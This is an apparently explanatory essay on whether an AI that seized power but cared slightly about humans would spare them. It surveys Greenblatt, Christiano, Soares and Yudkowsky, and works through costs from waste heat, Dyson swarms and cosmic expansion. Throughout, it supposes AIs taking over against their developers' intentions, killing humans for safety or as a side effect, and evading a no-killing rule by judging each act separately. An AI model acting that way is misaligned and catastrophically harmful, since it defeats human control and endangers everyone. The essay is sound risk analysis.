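# Would an AI that cares only slightly about humans spare them? One dominant AI compared with competing AIs

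## The claim and the steps needed to judge it

Many AI researchers take seriously the possibility of superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at practically every mental task. Some of them expect it to lead to a takeover, in which AIs acting against their developers' intentions seize effectively all power. Writers who share that worry disagree about what would happen to the people alive at the time. Some think the AIs would kill everyone, while others think AIs that cared about humans even a little would probably let them live, but without power.

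The hopeful view rests on how little an AI that can leave Earth would give up by keeping humans alive. Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, and a great many other stars are within the AI's reach. Ryan Greenblatt (2025) gives the strongest form of the claim in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He argues that keeping people alive would probably delay the AIs' growth by less than a month, and that this delay would lose them well under a billionth of the resources they will ever reach. An AI would therefore spare humans, even without loving them or having human values, if it were willing to give up a billionth of everything else it wants to keep them alive.

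Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, had argued much the same in a reply to Nate Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023). He added that so few resources are at stake that even a tiny preference decides the outcome, whether the AI slightly wants humans to survive or slightly wants them gone.

Slight concern means a motive to keep humans alive that is very weak compared with the AI's other aims, so that the AI would devote only on the order of a billionth of its resources or less to it. Sparing humans means acting so that people now living stay alive, whether on a habitable Earth, in a sealed shelter on a ruined one, or as uploads, which are digital copies of their minds run on a computer. Greenblatt notes that an AI with extremely little motivation to keep humans alive might well boil the oceans and keep people in such a shelter.

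He also doubts that such slight concern would do much to stop AIs from killing large numbers of people if that helped them take over, or if they actively wanted people dead. The claim is about what happens once the AIs have won and start to build.

### How an indifferent AI would kill everyone

The two camps mostly agree that an AI with no concern at all for humans would be deadly. Greenblatt thinks literal extinction is unlikely, but accepts that all humans would die if the AIs held effectively all power and had no reason of any kind to keep humans alive. He thinks the cause would probably be industrial expansion, meaning very fast growth of AI-run mining, energy production and manufacturing, on Earth and then in space. This would be side-effect extinction, the death of all humans from changes to Earth that were not intended to kill them.

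Heat is the most direct route. All the energy that a factory or a data centre uses ends up as heat, and a planet can get rid of heat only by radiating it into space, which it does in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature. Energy that sunlight did not bring, from fusion for instance, forces the planet to settle at a higher temperature. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, work out when the surface would reach the boiling point of water. (Smith works for the space company Blue Origin, which has an interest in moving industry off the planet, but the physics is standard.) Their condition is

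D = A × [(T₂/T₀)⁴ − 1]

where D is the yearly energy use, A the sunlight that Earth absorbs in a year, T₀ the starting temperature and T₂ the boiling point, 373 kelvin. Humanity now uses about 633 exajoules a year, and Earth absorbs roughly 3.8 million. With a T₀ of 288 kelvin, about today's average at ground level, the bracket comes to 1.8 and D to some 11,000 times present use. (Starting instead from 255 kelvin, the temperature at which the planet as a whole radiates, doubles the figure.)

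Energy use would reach eleven thousand times its present level after between 13 and 14 doublings. That would take about three centuries at growth of 3 percent a year, and about sixty years at the 15 percent that Nachtrieb and Smith think AI could bring to electricity demand. An industry that started from today's energy use and doubled every month would get there in a little over a year.

Waste heat would endanger people long before water boiled. By the same formula, the ground warms by 7 °C when waste heat equals a tenth of absorbed sunlight, about nine doublings from today. The next two doublings bring the warming to 13 °C and then 25 °C. These are the eventual temperature increases. The oceans take time to warm, so if energy use grew very fast, the actual warming would lag somewhat behind these figures. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, similarly find that for planets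 in general, energy use that grows by about 1 percent a year ends habitable conditions within roughly a thousand years, whether the energy comes from the planet or from its star.

*The Problem* (2025), an introduction to the subject from Soares's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a much shorter timetable. It argues that self-copying machinery directed by a very fast AI could make Earth uninhabitable within a few months through the combined effects of heat and waste products. For heat alone to do this in that time, energy use would have to double about every two weeks or faster, starting from today's level. The assumed growth rate, which nobody can check yet, strongly affects the date but has much less effect on the outcome, provided the AI keeps expanding on Earth and nothing makes it stop.

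Moving the industry into space would relieve the heat but could freeze Earth. An AI that wants as much energy as possible would eventually build a Dyson swarm, a very large set of collectors around the Sun that captures most of its light. Earth would freeze unless the AI left a gap for sunlight to reach it. Soares emphasizes this danger. Christiano considers a climate wrecked by rapid industry both more important and more plausible. The likely order of events supports his view, since an AI has to build a lot on the ground before it can enclose a star.

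The living world and the rock beneath it are also raw material. People often ask why an AI with access to the Sun would bother with Earth's small stock of energy. Soares answers that it can take both, and that the biosphere is worth burning as long as it yields more energy than collecting it uses. He recalls, though he warns that he has not redone the sum in years, that burning a square metre of biosphere gives about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area. If he is right, burning it would be a one-time gain worth about ten days of sunlight. Christiano calls this a rounding error next to the delay involved in keeping Earth livable, and he seems right about the size. But Soares's point is that an AI with no concern for humans has no reason to give up even a gain that small. Greenblatt's list of possible causes includes dismantling the planet itself.

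Soares gives one further reason an AI might kill humans. A humanity that has just built one superintelligence could build another, and killing people may be easier than watching them forever. That killing would be deliberate, so it falls outside side-effect extinction. Christiano replies that even a moderately advanced civilisation could make itself almost completely safe from human interference using far less than a trillionth of its resources. This is convincing for an AI whose power is secure but weaker for one that has barely won, and Christiano himself expects weaker AIs to be the ones that kill for safety.

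All of this assumes the AI wants to expand, but an AI might have modest aims or simply dislike change. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024) that a company whose AI wandered off into the woods with a small solar panel would count that as a failure and build a more ambitious one. Greenblatt reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. If several AIs hold some power and only a few of them want fast growth, the growth happens anyway unless the others reach an agreement with those few or fight them.

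Critch and Tsimerman describe many other routes to human extinction in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Critch's account of extinction through automated industry belongs under the case of competing AIs.

### What changes when the AI has rivals

The discussion so far has referred to a single AI. One commenter on Soares's post objected that the argument seemed to assume a single AI in charge of the world, which he thought unlikely. This objection also applies to the case for survival, because the sacrifice needed to spare humans looks tiny only when compared with everything that AIs will ever own.

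A dominant AI is a single AI, or a group acting as one, that holds effectively all power and has no rival able to take its resources. If it delays its expansion by a month, it loses only the very few stars that drift out of reach in that time. Competing AIs are several AIs with separate aims, none able to control the rest, that contend for energy, matter and territory. A month's delay may ruin one of them. If two equal rivals each double their industry every month and one pauses for a month to protect people, the other will be twice its size when it resumes.

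Christiano, the writer who argued most strongly that an AI would give up little by letting humans live, acknowledged in his reply to Soares that an AI competing with others might give up a great deal. A few days' extra speed gains almost nothing for AI society as a whole, but it can give one actor a much larger share of the total. He thought that if humanity died after a takeover, the most likely reason would be conflict between powerful AIs, rather than the indifference Soares had described.

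Greenblatt makes the same exception, but under two conditions. The AIs must be in a massive industrial race that they cannot escape by coordinating, and keeping humans alive must take a substantial fraction of any one AI's resources. If either condition fails, slight concern may still be enough for the AIs to spare humans.

Soares answered that he did not expect drawn-out fights over resources. He traced the disagreement to how hard it is for one AI to gain an advantage decisive enough to make any such fight short. Nobody in the exchange settled that question, and the answer determines how much weight the problem of rival AIs deserves.

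The dominant AI and the fully uncoordinated race are two ends of a range. Cases in between include one AI with a long but insecure lead, or a handful of AIs that compete for territory but keep some rules in common. Another commenter under Soares's post thought that several competing groups of AIs were quite plausible, but that they would still be very likely to act together against humans, as colonial powers did against the peoples they conquered while fighting one another. He wrote that this would look like a single AI from below. Coordination also does not guarantee that AIs will spare humans, because AIs that divide the universe by treaty can leave humans out of the treaty, as someone else in the thread pointed out.

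### The course of the debate

The dispute in its present form dates from April 2023, when Soares published his post and Christiano replied that it had not addressed the main point of disagreement, whether an AI would care a tiny amount. The two debated the question again later that year under another of Soares's posts, where Soares coined the word pseudokindness for a motive to satisfy the preferences of weak agents that already exist. In September 2024 Yudkowsky attacked a cruder argument, that the solar system is so large that AIs would have no use for Earth, and compared the hope for a little sunlight to the hope that a billionaire will hand over $77. MIRI put *The Problem* on its website in February 2025, and that September Yudkowsky and Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A page in its online supplement, *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, opens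 with the answer "Not in the way that matters." In notes published the same month, Greenblatt took the other side, arguing that many people would die in a takeover but probably not everyone. The essay *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* likewise predicts that humans will survive without power if AIs endorse their welfare even slightly. In a short LessWrong forum post in 2026, John Clark Levin recalled that Greenblatt's notes had prompted a good deal of discussion.

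Over those years the disagreement has narrowed. Few of these writers dispute that an AI indifferent to humans would kill people, or that a dominant AI would have enough resources to let them live. Judging the claim now requires answering seven questions, and the later answers depend on the earlier ones.

1. What does an AI give up by sparing humans, as a share of a named total, and how far does the price depend on whether people keep Earth, a shelter or only an upload?
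2. Which kinds of slight concern would lead an AI to pay that price, and which would leave people dead or changed past recognition?
3. Does the billionaire who keeps his $77 tell us anything about an AI that cares a little, as opposed to not at all?
4. How likely is it that one dominant AI would spare humans?
5. What does the same act cost an AI with rivals?
6. Would competition remove slight concern over time, as AIs better at gaining resources and making successors come to outnumber the rest?
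7. Could competing AIs agree to spare humans, so that none of them falls behind by doing it?

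## Estimating the price of sparing humans

An AI that keeps people alive on Earth gives up some sunlight and probably expands into space a little later than it could have. The lost sunlight can be calculated with simple geometry. The loss from the delay is harder to estimate because it depends on how fast AI-run industry would grow. An AI that plans to leave the solar system also loses much more from the delay than from the reduced sunlight.

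### Sunlight

The Sun shines equally in all directions. At Earth's distance, d, its light has spread over a sphere of area 4πd². Earth blocks a disc of area πR², where R is its radius, so its share of the light is

πR² / 4πd² = (R / 2d)²

With a radius of 6,371 km and a distance of 149.6 million km, the share is 4.5 in 10 billion. Yudkowsky uses the same figure in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* as the price of leaving a hole in a Dyson swarm. (He got it from an OpenAI model and checked its rough size by hand.)

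The hole would have to follow Earth around the Sun. The simplest way to guarantee that nothing ever shades Earth is to keep collectors out of every place its sunlight passes through in the course of a year. Those places form a band right around the Sun. At Earth's distance the band is 2πd long and 2R wide, so its share of the sphere is

(2πd × 2R) / 4πd² = R / d

or about 4 in 100,000. That is some 94,000 times the price of the moving hole.

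Steering the collectors avoids nearly all of this, because a collector has to be out of the way only when it would otherwise shade Earth. One that orbits at Mercury's distance, in the plane of Earth's orbit, passes between Earth and the Sun about every 116 days and takes less than seven hours to cross the Sun's disc. It could turn edge-on for those hours and collect light the rest of the time. But collectors fail and drift, so a gap that depends on steering slowly closes unless the AI keeps maintaining it.

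Both formulas treat the Sun as a point, although it is 109 times as wide as Earth. A swarm close to the Sun would need a bigger gap for people on Earth to see the whole disc. At Mercury's distance, the gap would take up about 1.4 in 100,000 of the swarm, even with perfect steering. But most of the light through the gap would miss Earth, and a second layer of collectors farther out could catch it, bringing the loss back down towards 4.5 in 10 billion.

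People in sealed shelters need far less. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so Yudkowsky puts the needs of everyone alive at 800 gigawatts, about 2 parts in 10¹⁵ of the Sun's output. Growing food and running the shelters might take a hundred times as much energy as the bodies themselves, but that would still be only about 2 parts in 10¹³.

All these are shares of one star's output. *The Edges of Our Universe*, by the philosopher Toby Ord (2021), gives 2 × 10¹⁷ watts for the sunlight Earth intercepts and 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts for all the galaxies that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach. Earth's sunlight is about 5 parts in 10³⁰ of that total. An AI that expected to collect the light of all those galaxies could leave Earth its sunlight for good and give up almost none of that energy.

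### What a delay costs

Keeping Earth habitable slows the AI down because it has to stop expanding on the ground before waste heat kills people. If it limits waste heat to 1 percent of the sunlight that Earth absorbs, the planet warms by no more than about 0.7 °C. By Nachtrieb and Smith's formula, industry reaches that limit after about six doublings of today's energy use. An indifferent AI could double its energy use another seven or eight times before the surface reached the boiling point of water. An AI that wanted to spare Earth would have to do that additional expansion in space.

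If industry doubled every 30 days on the ground and every 34 days in space, the AI would finish those doublings about a month late. If doubling took twice as long in space, the delay would be about seven and a half months. These doubling times are only illustrations, but they show where an estimate of "a month" could come from and how easily it could be wrong by a factor of several.

Christiano guessed that sparing humans would delay the AI by closer to a month than a year. He found MIRI's picture of much faster AI progress implausible, but thought that under it the delay would be more like hours or days. In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt thinks it very likely that keeping people physically alive would delay the AIs by less than a year. Faster industry shortens the delay because an AI that can do everything sooner also needs less time to work around humans.

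A delay reduces the resources an AI can reach because the universe is expanding at an accelerating rate. The space between distant groups of galaxies keeps growing, and beyond a certain distance it grows too fast for anything leaving Earth now to cross, even at the speed of light. Ord puts this limit at 16.5 billion light-years and estimates that about 20 billion galaxies, with between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars, lie within it.

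The limit moves inwards by about one light-year every year, measured in today's distances. The volume of a sphere goes with the cube of its radius, so a small loss of radius costs three times that share of the volume:

3 × (1 / 16.5 billion) ≈ 1 in 5.5 billion

Ord rounds this to 1 in 5 billion, or about three galaxies for each year of delay. A month's delay loses about 1 in 60 billion, an average of a quarter of a galaxy. The real losses come in clumps, since galaxies held together by gravity go out of reach together. By Ord's figures, a delay of a million years loses 0.02 percent of the galaxies, and a delay of a billion years loses 20 percent.

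The shares hardly depend on how fast the AI's spacecraft can travel. At a tenth of the speed of light, they can reach only a tenth as far, and so only a thousandth as many galaxies, but the edge of their reach also moves inwards a tenth as fast. Ord finds that the shares stay much the same for speeds between 2 and 100 percent of the speed of light. A better count of galaxies wouldn't change them much either. If astronomers found many more faint galaxies, both the number lost each year and the total would go up.

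Other sources support this distance. Astronomers often describe distance by redshift, the amount by which the expansion of the universe has stretched a galaxy's light. The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) puts the limit at a redshift of about 1.8, as Ord does. *A Map of the Universe*, an older paper, gives a limit of 1.69. It also includes an estimate that radio signals from Earth will eventually pass about 2 × 10²¹ stars, near the low end of Ord's range.

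The AI would also lose the light that stars give off while it waits. The Sun has about five billion years left, so each year of waiting wastes around 2 in 10 billion of its remaining light, about the same as the share of galaxies lost. If the AI could use only starlight, this might roughly double its total loss. But Ord notes that stars turn less than 0.1 percent of their mass into light, whereas matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7 percent. If the AI could use that energy, the wasted starlight would add very little to the loss.

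The weakest assumption here is that the density of dark energy, the unexplained cause of the acceleration, never changes. Ord takes this from the standard model of cosmology and grants that some evidence casts doubt on it. If dark energy weakened only a little, the expansion would still accelerate and the results would be roughly similar. If the acceleration stopped for good, there would be no limit on which galaxies could eventually be reached, so a short delay would put none permanently out of reach.

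### A habitable Earth, shelters or uploads

Christiano guessed that an AI could gain between a trillionth and a billionth of its resources by killing humans rather than letting them live. By Ord's figures, a delay of about two days would lose a trillionth of the reachable galaxies, and a delay of about five years would lose a billionth. The loss from a delay of a month or a year is therefore well inside Christiano's range.

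Greenblatt thinks preserving Earth, the option that uses the most resources, would probably take no more than a billionth of all the resources the AIs will ever reach. Keeping people in their own bodies on a ruined Earth would take less, probably well under a billionth. Keeping them only as uploads might take about a trillionth, possibly less.

The AI could lose far less than a billionth of the reachable galaxies by building shelters. It would need to build them before the heat became deadly, while its industry was still fairly small. Suppose its industry doubles every month and it starts building after nine doublings, when it uses about 500 times as much energy as humanity does today. If it puts a tenth of its output into shelters for a month, they get more energy than the world now uses in four years. This delays the AI's growth by a tenth of a month, or three days, which loses it about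 1.5 in a trillion of the reachable galaxies, slightly more than Greenblatt's figure for uploads.

Uploading people could take even fewer resources, because the AI could use Earth freely after scanning everyone. But if sparing humans may use only a trillionth of the AI's resources, it can delay its expansion by only about two days, so it would have to scan eight billion people very quickly or scan them while expanding. Greenblatt also counts an upload as survival only if the person would accept it on reflection. For people who would not, a shelter is the remaining option that takes the fewest resources.

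| What the AI gives up | Share | Total the share is taken of |
|---|---|---|
| Sunlight for a habitable Earth, with steered collectors | 4.5 in 10 billion | The Sun's output |
| Sunlight for a habitable Earth, with an empty band around the Sun | 4 in 100,000 | The Sun's output |
| Power for shelters, at 100 times what people's bodies use | 2 in 10 trillion | The Sun's output |
| Sunlight for a habitable Earth | 5 in 10³⁰ | The power of all reachable galaxies |
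| A year's delay (Ord) | 1 in 5 billion | All reachable galaxies |
| A month's delay | 1 in 60 billion | All reachable galaxies |
| Any way of letting humans live (Christiano) | 1 in a billion to 1 in a trillion | The AI's resources |
| Habitable Earth, all costs (Greenblatt) | Probably under 1 in a billion | All resources the AIs ever reach |
| People in their own bodies on a ruined Earth (Greenblatt) | Probably well under 1 in a billion | All resources the AIs ever reach |
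| Shelters on a ruined Earth, three days' delay | About 1.5 in a trillion | All reachable galaxies |
| Uploads (Greenblatt) | About 1 in a trillion, perhaps less | All resources the AIs ever reach |

Christiano's and Greenblatt's figures are guesses, and the three-day delay for shelters is based on an invented growth rate. The shares of sunlight are calculated from measured distances, but they matter least to an AI that goes on to other stars.

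### Objections to these figures

A billionth of the reachable galaxies is still 20 galaxies. Even a month's delay loses between 2 and 200 stars for every person now alive, depending on where the true number of stars lies in Ord's range. An AI that had good uses for all those stars might not consider this a small sacrifice.

Ord thinks the proportion lost is what matters. In *The Precipice* (2020), he argues that losing whole galaxies every year gives humanity no reason to rush, because a year's delay is worthwhile if it makes spacecraft faster, or the journey more likely to succeed, by just one part in 5 billion. The same reasoning applies to an AI whose expansion might go wrong. But the lost stars still have some value, and an AI already certain of success would gain nothing from waiting except the survival of humans, so whether it would wait depends on what it wants.

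The galaxies lost to a month's delay lie at the very edge of what the AI can reach. Ord calculates that spacecraft moving at the speed of light would get to half of the reachable galaxies within 30 billion years and to 99 percent within 100 billion. The lost galaxies would have been among the very last reached, and nothing sent there could ever come back or even signal home. An AI that cared less about such remote prospects would count the delay as a smaller loss than the table suggests.

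#### Taking the Sun apart

A Dyson swarm uses only the Sun's light, but an AI might also want the Sun's matter. The Sun holds nearly all the matter within four light-years of Earth, and most of the energy in that matter will never come out as sunlight. Leaving the Sun whole would give up only one star among at least 10²¹ within reach. The loss would be much larger if the AI then had to wait for material from the next star, 4.25 light-years away. That journey would take more than 42 years at a tenth of the speed of light, and a delay that long would lose about 8 in a billion of the resources within reach, well above Greenblatt's limit.

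Such a wait seems unlikely. The AI could build its first swarm and its first spacecraft from planets and asteroids. Lifting all the Sun's gas out of its gravity would take as much energy as the Sun gives off in more than 20 million years, so the AI couldn't use most of the Sun's mass early on unless it had a much stronger source of power.

If the AI did take the Sun apart, it could light Earth artificially, and people might lose nothing but the Sun itself. Replacing all of Earth's sunlight for five billion years by fusing hydrogen would use about 2 parts in 100 billion of the Sun's mass. The AI would have to keep most of the remaining mass inside Earth's orbit, or Earth would drift away, but it could turn that mass into machines.

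#### The first years

Early on, Earth is a very large part of the AI's resources, because all of its industry starts there and the planet has about half the mass of the solar system's four rocky planets. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post argued that air, food and a protected place to live become expensive once an economy is rapidly turning Earth into a Dyson swarm, so an AI willing to spend only a dollar on someone's survival would not provide them. Another commenter pointed out that having more energy in the near future lets the AI launch more spacecraft sooner and reach more stars before the expansion of the universe carries them away.

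Both are right that resources are worth more early than late. But while industry grows exponentially, giving up even a large part of it costs only a short delay. If the AI gives up a share s of its industry at some moment and then grows as before, it falls behind by

delay = doubling time × log₂(1 / (1 − s))

Giving up half its resources sets the AI back by one doubling, and giving up 99.9 percent sets it back by about ten. If its resources double every month, ten doublings take ten months, and a delay that long would make it lose less than 1 in 6 billion of the reachable galaxies. The formula assumes that the remaining resources can grow as fast as before. That might be false if Earth had something the AI could not find or make elsewhere, such as its only working chip factories in the first weeks.

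An AI with rivals could lose its position during those ten months, a risk that the share of distant galaxies lost to delay doesn't include. Even without rivals, an AI may care more about having things soon than about having more of them in the end. Greenblatt lists this kind of impatience among the reasons why slight concern might not be enough, because the AI could then count a month's delay as a loss of far more than one part in a million. Even mild impatience could have this effect. If the AI values everything 1 percent less for each year it has to wait, a month's delay takes away about 1 part in 1,200 of all it hopes to gain, some 50 million times the share of galaxies lost.

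## Telling which kinds of slight concern would pay

An AI that delays its growth for a month loses something like 170 billion stars, about 1 in 60 billion of those it could ever reach. Whether it accepts that loss depends on whether it cares about the number of stars or the fraction, so two AIs that both care slightly about humans can make opposite choices.

People in this debate have at least four kinds of concern in mind. In the tests below, R is everything the AI expects to own in the end, and c is the share of R it would give up by sparing humans.

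- An AI with a fixed-share concern sets aside a share f of whatever it has for keeping humans alive. It pays if f is greater than c.
- An AI with a fixed-value concern treats human survival as worth a set amount v, and values everything else in proportion to the resources it can use. It pays if v is greater than c × R, so it stops paying once R is large enough.
- An AI that refuses to kill doesn't compare amounts. It pays at every decision in which it recognises that one of its options would kill someone.
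- An AI may care about something close to humans, such as human approval or human-like company. It keeps people alive only if nothing else it could make with the same resources would satisfy that concern better.

### Fixed share against fixed value

For an AI with a fixed-share concern, R drops out of the comparison, because its budget for humans and the price of sparing them both grow with R. Diminishing returns can produce this behaviour. Suppose the AI values resources by their logarithm, so that every doubling is worth the same to it, and adds a bonus w if humans survive. Sparing them reduces its resources from R to (1 − c)R, so it pays if

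w > ln R − ln((1 − c)R) = −ln(1 − c) ≈ c

An AI whose aims work like a committee could also devote some resources to keeping humans alive. If one member in a billion wants this and the members share all resources equally, that member always has a billionth of them to use for it.

A reader of Greenblatt's notes on the Redwood Research blog gave a good example of a fixed-value concern. The reader imagined an AI that loses 1 unit of value for each human it kills, gains 1,000 units from each star it uses, and gains 10 units from each star humans use. It would never give humans a star, because it gains a hundred times as much by using the star itself. But it would lose 8 billion units by killing all eight billion people, as much as it gains from 8 million stars. The reader thought such an AI very unlikely to arise, but concluded that it would slow its expansion to keep people alive.

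Ord's figures lead to the opposite conclusion. The middle of his range is 10²² reachable stars, and a month's delay would lose a 60-billionth of them, or about 170 billion stars. This AI would give up only 8 million stars for human survival, about 20,000 times too few, so it would accept a delay of about two minutes. An AI that set aside a billionth of its resources for humans would give up as many as 10 trillion stars, so it would easily accept the whole month.

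| What the AI expects to own | Price of a month's delay | Fixed share of 1 in a billion | Fixed value of 8 million stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Sun | Far less than one star | Pays | Pays |
| One galaxy of 100 billion stars | About 2 stars | Pays (up to 100 stars) | Pays |
| 5 million such galaxies | About 8 million stars | Pays (up to 500 million stars) | About to stop paying |
| 10²² stars, all that it can reach | About 170 billion stars | Pays (up to 10 trillion stars) | Does not pay |

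The table counts only the loss from delay and keeps it at 1 in 60 billion throughout. That figure is about right even if only the Sun is considered, which has about five billion years left.

An AI that valued humanity at eight million stars would value each person at a thousandth of a star. That is generous by any human standard, since a thousandth of the Sun's output is nearly 20 billion times the power that humanity now uses. But the AI would still let everyone die rather than wait a month, because it would wait only if it valued each person at more than 20 stars.

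R is what the AI expects to own in the end, which may be very different from what it owns when it decides. An AI that plans from the start to settle every reachable galaxy belongs in the last row even when it has only a few factories. The fixed-value AI in the example would wait a month only if it expected to stay fairly small, or thought its chance of ever reaching those galaxies was below about 1 in 20,000.

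### The dispute under Greenblatt's notes

In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt treats slight concern as a willingness to spend a billionth to a trillionth of all resources on humans. One commenter called it a fallacy to infer that an AI that cares slightly about humans would give them a small percentage of its resources. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents, and has no special liking for variety, would buy only peaches, rather than making apples 1 percent of their shopping. If sparing humans delayed the AI enough to lose it a galaxy, it would lose a hundred billion stars however many other galaxies it owned. So the commenter thought a small concern would make no difference unless the AI's motives had some extra feature, such as steeply diminishing returns on everything else.

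Greenblatt replied that he meant an AI that will give up a little in the decisions it actually faces, and that would still set aside a billionth of its resources after learning that it was extremely rich. He said he was not assuming diminishing returns or a taste for variety. He would call the apples a slight preference, and he agreed that the size of the universe can outweigh such a preference.

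This definition makes his claim clear, but it doesn't show how often training would produce such an AI. The commenter thought that relative caring describes humans and minds that work like a parliament fairly well, but fits ordinary reinforcement-learning agents (systems trained by rewarding them for results) badly. Greenblatt thinks relative caring is a natural form for concern to take. Neither offered much evidence.

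Another objection was that Greenblatt's argument depended on a superintelligence sharing people's scope insensitivity, the habit of valuing a little of a good about as much as a lot of it. Someone with this habit might offer the same sum to save two thousand birds as to save two hundred thousand. The objector thought an advanced mind very unlikely to keep the habit, because in its general form it would badly damage the mind's abilities. Greenblatt answered that a superintelligence might well have preferences that don't grow in proportion to resources, and that these could be very inhuman.

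The point about damaged abilities seems too strong. An investor who maximises the logarithm of wealth is consistent and as good at arithmetic as anyone else. They differ from an investor who values every dollar equally mainly in turning down bets that risk losing almost everything. But the same caution creates a problem for Greenblatt, because an AI with diminishing returns has less to gain from staking a secure small share on a bid for total power. The AIs that do attempt a takeover may therefore more often be ones that value every unit of resources equally.

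#### Many small concerns at once

As another commenter argued, an AI might set aside shares of its wealth and still neglect humans because it cares as much or more about a vast number of other things. The test can account for this. If the AI divides its resources equally among n aims, including keeping humans alive, it spares them when 1/n is greater than c. For a month's delay, n must be below 60 billion.

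That is a lot of aims, but Christiano's argument allows for more. He thinks that the messier an AI's preferences are, the likelier it is that at least one part in a trillion of them is kind, because there are more chances for some of them to be kind. If an AI had a trillion equal preferences and exactly one was kind, that one would control a trillionth of the resources, enough for a delay of about two days. By the earlier estimates, this might be enough for uploads, but it would be slightly too little for shelters and far too little for a habitable Earth.

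The same commenter described an AI that chooses the best use for each block of resources separately, without setting any aside for humans. Helping humans is always one of the options but never the best one, so, as with the peaches and apples, humans get nothing however many blocks the AI has.

#### Concern that never becomes a plan

The commenter who wrote about peaches also imagined an AI that can replace each galaxy with something it likes, including a preserved Earth. If it chose in a single step, with some randomness, it would occasionally choose Earth. But a real project takes many steps, and at each one the AI can drop it for something it wants more. If the AI had an even chance of dropping the project at each of twenty steps, it would finish fewer than one such project in a million.

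A competent planner wouldn't toss a coin at each step, so the example exaggerates. Still, Greenblatt lists a similar worry among his exceptions. People and organisations almost never do a good job of pursuing extremely small priorities that need few resources and are unrelated to their main business, because even these need someone's attention. He thinks an AI running a massive industrial expansion might handle this better. He considers it plausible but unlikely that an AI would be slightly motivated to keep humans alive, know that it was, and never get around to it.

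### An AI that refuses to kill

Greenblatt concedes that an AI which cares only about how matter ends up arranged would have no reason to keep humans, who just happened to be using the matter first. But he points out that people often care about more than the final arrangement. He says even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on a planet to gain one more galaxy.

An AI with a motive like that would give up a billionth of its resources as readily as a trillionth, however rich it became. Whether it spared humans would depend on which acts it counted as killing. Side-effect extinction is a hard case for a rule against killing because, by definition, the changes that cause it aren't made in order to kill. Suppose it takes 10,000 power plants to heat Earth past the point at which people can survive. If the AI considers each plant separately, it can truthfully conclude every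 time that building it would kill no one. The rule protects people only if the AI applies it to the whole building programme, and to deaths that it foresees but doesn't intend.

The rule also barely covers helping people. An AI that never killed anyone might still take over land and power until food stopped reaching the cities, and then treat feeding people as optional.

Keeping such a rule can get harder over time. The essay *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* illustrates this with a session of Factorio, a video game in which a player stranded on another planet builds factories to get home. The player was determined not to harm the native creatures, and when the only known oil lay under one of their colonies, spent a long time finding oil elsewhere. Meanwhile, creatures near one of the iron mines kept attacking, and destroying their small settlement came to seem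 convenient and even merciful. The player never did it, but only because a distraction happened to end the game first. An AI that merely disliked killing would face the same temptation at every new mine, while one with a strict rule would not.

### Caring about people, or about something like them

Christiano thinks it is fairly natural for a mind to care about weak agents who already exist. In his 2023 exchange with Soares, he pointed to humans, the only highly intelligent minds anyone has observed. People enjoy the sight of cows, a taste that well-designed cow-shaped objects might satisfy better, but they also care a little that actual cows get what the cows want. He thinks humanity would devote much more than a millionth of its resources to the preferences of whatever weak agents happened to exist, and he asked why anyone should be confident that AIs will have a million times less of this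 kindness.

Christiano argued that kindness at such low levels takes too few resources for selection to work against it. He added that AIs learn from the writing of people who are often kind, and that during training they benefit from being kind to humans, or at least appearing to be. Yudkowsky had answered that human kindness came from a series of accidents, such as the need to trade favours and the habit of using empathy to predict other people. Christiano took the number of these factors as evidence for his own view. If ten separate factors each add a little kindness, other minds will have factors of their own, and a sum of ten factors varies less than a single one does.

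One counterargument did impress him. Evolution shaped people mostly while they were not very clever, but developers keep training an AI as it gets smarter. If kindness regularly lowers the AI's reward, that training will eventually remove the kindness.

The way people treat animals gives only limited support to the idea that an AI with slight concern for humans would spare them. In a later thread, a commenter objected that humanity spends far more on eating animals than on protecting them. Christiano's claim allows for this, because he says that people kill cows when it meaningfully helps them with something else, but wouldn't do it for an arbitrarily small gain. The human example therefore supports only kindness that requires giving up almost nothing. It is good evidence about an AI that judges what it gives up as a share of its total resources, but poor evidence about one that judges it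 by the number of stars lost.

#### Pseudokindness

Soares granted that people now living would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on satisfying their preferences in precisely the right way, but he expects most ways of satisfying them to end badly for the people concerned. He called the motive pseudokindness because he thought "kindness" implied too much that nobody had specified. If an AI granted people's wishes, only the most careful would still be alive and well afterwards. An AI that wants to satisfy a baby's preferences has to decide whether the baby should grow up. An AI could judge preferences by what people say they want, by what their behaviour suggests, or by what they would want if they knew more and had thought for longer.

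He also doubts that humans are pseudokind. He might pay $5 for all fish to have their preferences satisfied, but not if the same $5 could help the fish grow wiser and learn the meaning of friendship. A commenter under Greenblatt's notes took this further by imagining a planet of conscious beings who have a settled wish to build a machine that turns them and their children into paperclips. The commenter predicted that many humans would demand violent intervention regardless of that wish.

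These cases show that people mix respect for others' wishes with opinions about what others ought to wish, but they matter more for what kind of life people would have under the AI than for whether its industrial expansion would kill them. An AI could easily work out that people don't want the oceans to boil, even if it misread many of their other preferences.

#### Substitutes

Another of Soares's arguments does bear on survival. He says an AI can easily avoid spending even a trillionth of its resources on something if there is a slightly different thing nearby that it likes better. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Yudkowsky argue that developers don't get the aims they train for. Evolution gave people a taste for sweetness because sugary food contained energy, and people went on to invent sucralose, which is sweet but provides almost no energy. An AI that humans rewarded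 for pleasing them might similarly come to want something that humans supplied during training when they were pleased, and later find a purer source of it. Soares and Yudkowsky can therefore allow, in the book's online supplement, that AIs might care about humans but deny that they would care in a way that matters. In his reply to Greenblatt's notes, Soares said that weak preferences about humans would probably get distorted, and that existing people probably wouldn't be the best way to satisfy them.

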